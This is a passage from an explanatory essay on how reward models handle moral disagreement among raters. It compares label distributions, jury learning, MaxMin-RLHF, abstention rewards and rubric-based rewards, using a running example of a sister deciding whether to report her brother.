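| Evenly spaced scores, lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came from the cautious score. Both versions predicted a spread, but they did worse than the standard model when the researchers used the mean instead. Even with the cautious score, the harmful reply came out ahead far more often than when the model was trained only on harmlessness.

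The same predictions give a rough measure of hidden disagreement in a whole dataset, which is the share of the variation in scores that the replies account for. The rest is attributed to hidden context, so a lower share suggests more hidden disagreement. For the normal version, the share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. For the other version, the shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because the two versions differ so much on the same data, the measure is better for comparing datasets than for estimating how much disagreement any one contains.

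Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results when they trained the normal version on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. It picked the reply an annotator preferred 53% of the time on MultiPref and 57% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing and 65% to 68% for standard models. They then changed the training to use ties and the strength of each preference, and to allow for annotators judging similar replies alike. The revised model matched the standard ones on preferences. It also gave strongly divided pairs a higher disagreement score than agreed pairs 62% of the time on MultiPref and 58% on HelpSteer2. A model that predicted the full distribution of one-to-five ratings reached 65% on HelpSteer2. These results are better than those of the standard models, which did slightly worse than chance, but a developer who relied on the scores would still misjudge many cases.

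A normal distribution also has only one peak, so it represents a reply that half the raters love and half hate as middling with a wide spread. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) presents reward models whose predictions can have several peaks. On HelpSteer2 replies with repeated ratings, predictions with several peaks were more common where people disagreed more.

The cautious score also has a moral drawback, because it penalises divisive replies regardless of which side is right. In a society divided over slavery, raters would have disagreed widely about advice to help someone escape. If both sides had given middling scores to advice to keep quiet, the penalty would have trained a chatbot to recommend keeping quiet.

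### Letting the developer choose a jury

A spread of scores shows that people disagree but not who disagrees. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that keeps track of who gave each label. It needs individual labels and facts about each rater, such as gender, race and politics. It learns to predict how every rater in the dataset would label a new item, much as Ren and colleagues' model did for moral themes. The developer then chooses the makeup of a jury, such as six men and six women. The program draws raters who match the description, predicts their answers and averages them. It repeats the draw 100 times to get a stable verdict, which the developer could use as a reward.

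Suppose half the raters in the sister's case have hired staff, and 75% of them prefer A, compared with 35% of the rest. That gives the overall 55%. On a jury of twelve with six seats for each group, an average of 6.6 jurors would favour A. If two of the employers' seats go to people who have never hired anyone, the average drops to 5.8, and the chatbot learns to give B instead, even though no rater has changed their mind.

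Gordon and colleagues tested the system on toxic online comments, which raise some of the same issues as moral verdicts. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design a jury for an imaginary platform and could analyse 16 of the designs. In the dataset, 74% of raters were white. The share of non-white people was 2.9 times as high in the moderators' juries as in the dataset, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. On a rating scale where 1 meant slightly toxic, the system's predictions for the chosen jurors were off by 0.62 on average, while a standard classifier's were off by 1.05.

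The juries reversed the standard classifier's decision on 13.6% of comments. People were more divided about those comments, with random pairs of raters disagreeing 46% of the time, compared with 37% for the others. Some of the reversals probably have nothing to do with who was on the jury, because the new system also predicted the average of the original raters better than the standard classifier did, with an error of 0.27 against 0.41. The two systems would therefore sometimes differ even with the same raters.

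A jury can only include people whose labels are in the dataset. Gordon and colleagues dropped about 4% of the juries they tried to fill because the moderators had asked for more people with some combination of traits than the dataset contained. Most moral datasets record nothing about their raters, so they can't support a jury. Gordon and colleagues also acknowledge that a developer can choose a bad jury, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier.

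### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, take the decision about seats away from the developer and replace it with a rule. They prove that a single reward model serves a group worse the smaller the group is and the more its preferences stand out. Their alternative needs comparisons that record which rater made each one, and it works as follows:

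1. Start with a separate reward model for each group, with the number of groups fixed in advance.
2. Assign each rater to the group whose reward model best predicts that rater's choices.
3. Retrain each group's reward model on its members' choices, and repeat the second and third steps until the groups stop changing.
4. Train the chatbot in rounds. In each round, find the group with the lowest average reward and update the chatbot to raise it, minus the usual penalty for departing from the starting model.

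To apply this to the sister, suppose each group gives 1 point to its first choice, 0.5 to its second and 0 to its last, and ignore the penalty. If the chatbot gives A with probability *a* and otherwise gives B, the larger group gets 0.5 + 0.5*a* on average and the smaller one gets 1 − *a*. The lower of the two is highest when they are equal, at *a* = 1/3, so the chatbot learns to give A a third of the time and B two-thirds of the time. The calculation doesn't use the groups' sizes, so a 99–1 split would give the same result. *MPO* (2025) relates the rule to a weighted sum of the groups' rewards with the least favourable weights, which don't depend on group size either.

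The calculation compares scores between groups, which votes can't justify. A Bradley–Terry model uses only differences in score, so adding half a point to all of the smaller group's scores would fit its votes just as well. But that group would look better off, and the chatbot would give A two-thirds of the time instead of one-third. Someone has to decide before training what counts as being equally badly off.

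Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments avoid the hardest conflicts. In the first, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. GPT-2, a small model, wrote positive reviews that were too long when trained on a single reward, while the new method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The same review can satisfy both groups, but a reply to the sister can't recommend both reporting her brother and leaving the matter to him.

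In the second experiment, GPT-4 played the raters. When one group outnumbered the other ten to one, a single reward model predicted 72% of the majority's choices and only 42% of the minority's. The researchers then trained a larger model, Tulu2-7B, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained version. On one dataset, the model trained with the new method won 58% of comparisons by one group's standards and 56% by the other's, while the model trained with the single reward from the ten-to-one mix won 56% and 45%. However, the new method had learned its groups from an even mix of raters, so a single reward trained on an even mix is a fairer comparison. The new method beat that by only about 1 to 8 points across three datasets. With 50 test prompts, a different result on one prompt changes the score by about two points, so most of these differences could easily be chance.

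### Giving no reward, or rewarding both sides

A developer can also leave contested cases out of the reward. If every reply to the sister earns the same reward, the best solution to the training problem keeps the starting model's behaviour on that case. A chatbot that advised reporting 90% of the time because of its earlier training would continue to do so, apart from any change caused by training on similar cases.

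To teach a model to hold back, the reward has to make declining worthwhile. Suppose a reply earns 1 if it matches a random rater's first choice, loses *c* if it doesn't, and earns 0 if it declines to take sides. A reply that a share *p* of raters prefers earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, so declining is better whenever

*p* < *c* / (1 + *c*).

For reply A, with 55% support, the model should decline if *c* is above about 1.22. If *c* is 9, it should decline whenever fewer than 90% of raters agree. The right value of *c* depends on how bad it is to give people advice they would reject compared with giving them none, which the vote doesn't measure.

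The developer could instead reward the chatbot for explaining why many people would report the brother and why many others would not. This gives the sister reasons to consider, but the developer has to decide how much support a view needs to be included. With a low threshold, the chatbot would present fringe opinions as serious options.

A chatbot can also respond to ambiguity by asking a question instead of explaining several possibilities. If raters disagree because some imagine a surgeon and others a shop assistant, the most useful reply may be to ask what the brother does. Existing model judges may discourage such questions. Zhang and colleagues found that, on a set of ambiguous requests, a model judge gave an average of 8.48 out of 10 to replies that covered several readings and 6.94 to replies that asked for clarification. Among the most divisive ambiguous prompts in WildBench, they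 found six where one model had asked the user a question, and that model lost on five of them. A developer who used such a judge as the reward would train the chatbot to cover every possibility when one question might settle the matter. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive items from general tests of ability, which avoids penalising either approach.

### Marking the reasoning

Rubric rewards score an answer's reasoning rather than its verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) is a benchmark of 1,000 dilemmas that its creators think have more than one defensible conclusion. For each dilemma, one of 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, weighted from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). A second expert could add or edit criteria. A model then judges whether an answer meets each criterion, and an answer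 scores highest when it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones. MoReBench is a test, but *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* used a similar weighted checklist as a training reward.

In the sister's case, a rubric might include criteria for considering the applicants who lost out to her brother, the danger to the public, his livelihood and the family's trust. A chatbot could earn full marks with either A or B by covering these points, so the reward would not favour either verdict. However, it would favour longer answers, which tend to meet more criteria. MoReBench notes this tendency and also reports scores corrected for length.

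Markers agree well on whether an answer meets a given criterion. Two experts independently marked answers from three models on 100 dilemmas, about 7,200 decisions in all, and reached a kappa of 0.75. The model judge had an F1 of at least 76% against one of the two experts, chosen at random. These figures are considerably better than the agreement on preferences in HelpSteer2 or MultiPref, but they measure agreement on how to apply an existing rubric.

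It is much less clear how closely two experts' rubrics would agree if they wrote them independently, because the second expert saw the first one's draft. Suppose one expert gives 3 points for considering the rejected applicants and 1 for considering the family, and another does the reverse. An answer that discusses only the applicants would earn 75% under the first rubric and 25% under the second, even if every marker agreed on which points it covered.

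One result suggests that writers do differ. Experts wrote what they considered high-quality reasoning for 30 of the dilemmas, and it scored an average of only 0.53 out of 1. Another group argued for the opposite conclusions and scored 0.55. The limit of about 500 words may explain part of the shortfall, but experts apparently left out much of what other experts considered essential.

The average scores of 0.53 and 0.55 would be close even if every rubric strongly favoured one side. The first group argued for randomly chosen conclusions, so each group would have argued for the favoured side about half the time. The closeness of the averages therefore doesn't support the researchers' claim that the rubrics favour neither conclusion. The gap between the two scores on each dilemma would be more informative.

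Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, asked language models to write their own rubrics and compared these with the human ones. Rubrics from three leading models covered 84% to 89% of the weighted content of the human rubrics, although the same models' ordinary answers had scored only 68% to 72%. On 100 dilemmas, the rubrics from 11 models contained 5,748 criteria with no human counterpart, while the human rubrics contained 2,542 with no counterpart in the model's version. The model rubrics more often rewarded answers for separating facts from assumptions or connecting reasons to a conclusion. The models and humans had about equal numbers of extra criteria on consequences. The high coverage is less impressive because a model with only 3 billion parameters reached 81%. The paper also gives no figure for how much of one philosopher's rubric another philosopher's would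 cover, which would show how far experts agree.

The wording of criteria also affects scores. Zhu and Lazar paired human and model criteria that made nearly the same point and applied both to the same answers. The answers met the human version 81% of the time and the model version 89%, often because the human version added a further condition. The benchmark's instructions say that a criterion should reflect what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the human criteria broke this rule, and after it rewrote them, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Zhu and Lazar conclude that the original benchmark understated the models' ability. That is plausible, but a language model decided which criteria were too strict, and looser criteria are easier to meet whether or not they are fairer. Either way, the disagreement about how specific a criterion should be changed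 the average score by about 18 points, more than the gap between the best and worst of the 13 models.

### Decisions that remain

The table brings together what each design would train in the sister's case.

| Reward | What the chatbot learns to do | What someone still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Label distribution | Predict the 55–45 split | How to turn the split into a reply |
| Spread of scores, mean | Give A | Which part of the range to use |
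| Spread of scores, lowest 1% | Give B | Which part of the range to use |
| Jury | Give A, or B if two seats change hands | Who sits on the jury |
| Worst-off group | Give A a third of the time and B otherwise | How many groups there are and how to compare their scores |
| No reward | Keep its earlier habits | How much disagreement is too much |
| Account of both sides | Explain the reasons for A and for B | Which views deserve a place |
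| Rubric | Give A or B with thorough reasoning | Who writes and weights the criteria |

Each choice in the last column affects what the sister hears, and none of them follows from the votes. Wojtowicz and colleagues make the same point about recent proposals to collect each person's preferences separately, which don't specify how to combine them. A sceptic might conclude that the developer's opinion still shapes the reward under these designs, only through the settings instead of the labels. A developer who wants the chatbot to say B could pick the lowest 1%, or a jury likely to favour B, and present the result as respect for disagreement.

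Gordon and colleagues reply that a majority vote also has a jury, but one that nobody deliberately chose and that outsiders can't see. In their example, an activist whose posts were removed by a classifier may wonder whether the people who labelled its training data had different politics, and currently cannot find out. They propose that organisations publish the composition of their juries and let outsiders try other compositions. They compare this to the American procedure for objecting when a lawyer removes jurors on improper grounds.

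The reply is only partly convincing. Publishing a rule doesn't give anyone the power to change it, and some of these rules are easier to examine than others. Anyone can read a rubric or a list of jury seats, but an algorithm forms the groups in MaxMin-RLHF, and they may not match any group that people would recognise. Still, a critic of an explicit rule can say which part is wrong. Gordon and colleagues' system can also calculate the smallest change to a jury that would reverse a decision. In the sister's case, it would show that the verdict depends on two of the twelve seats.
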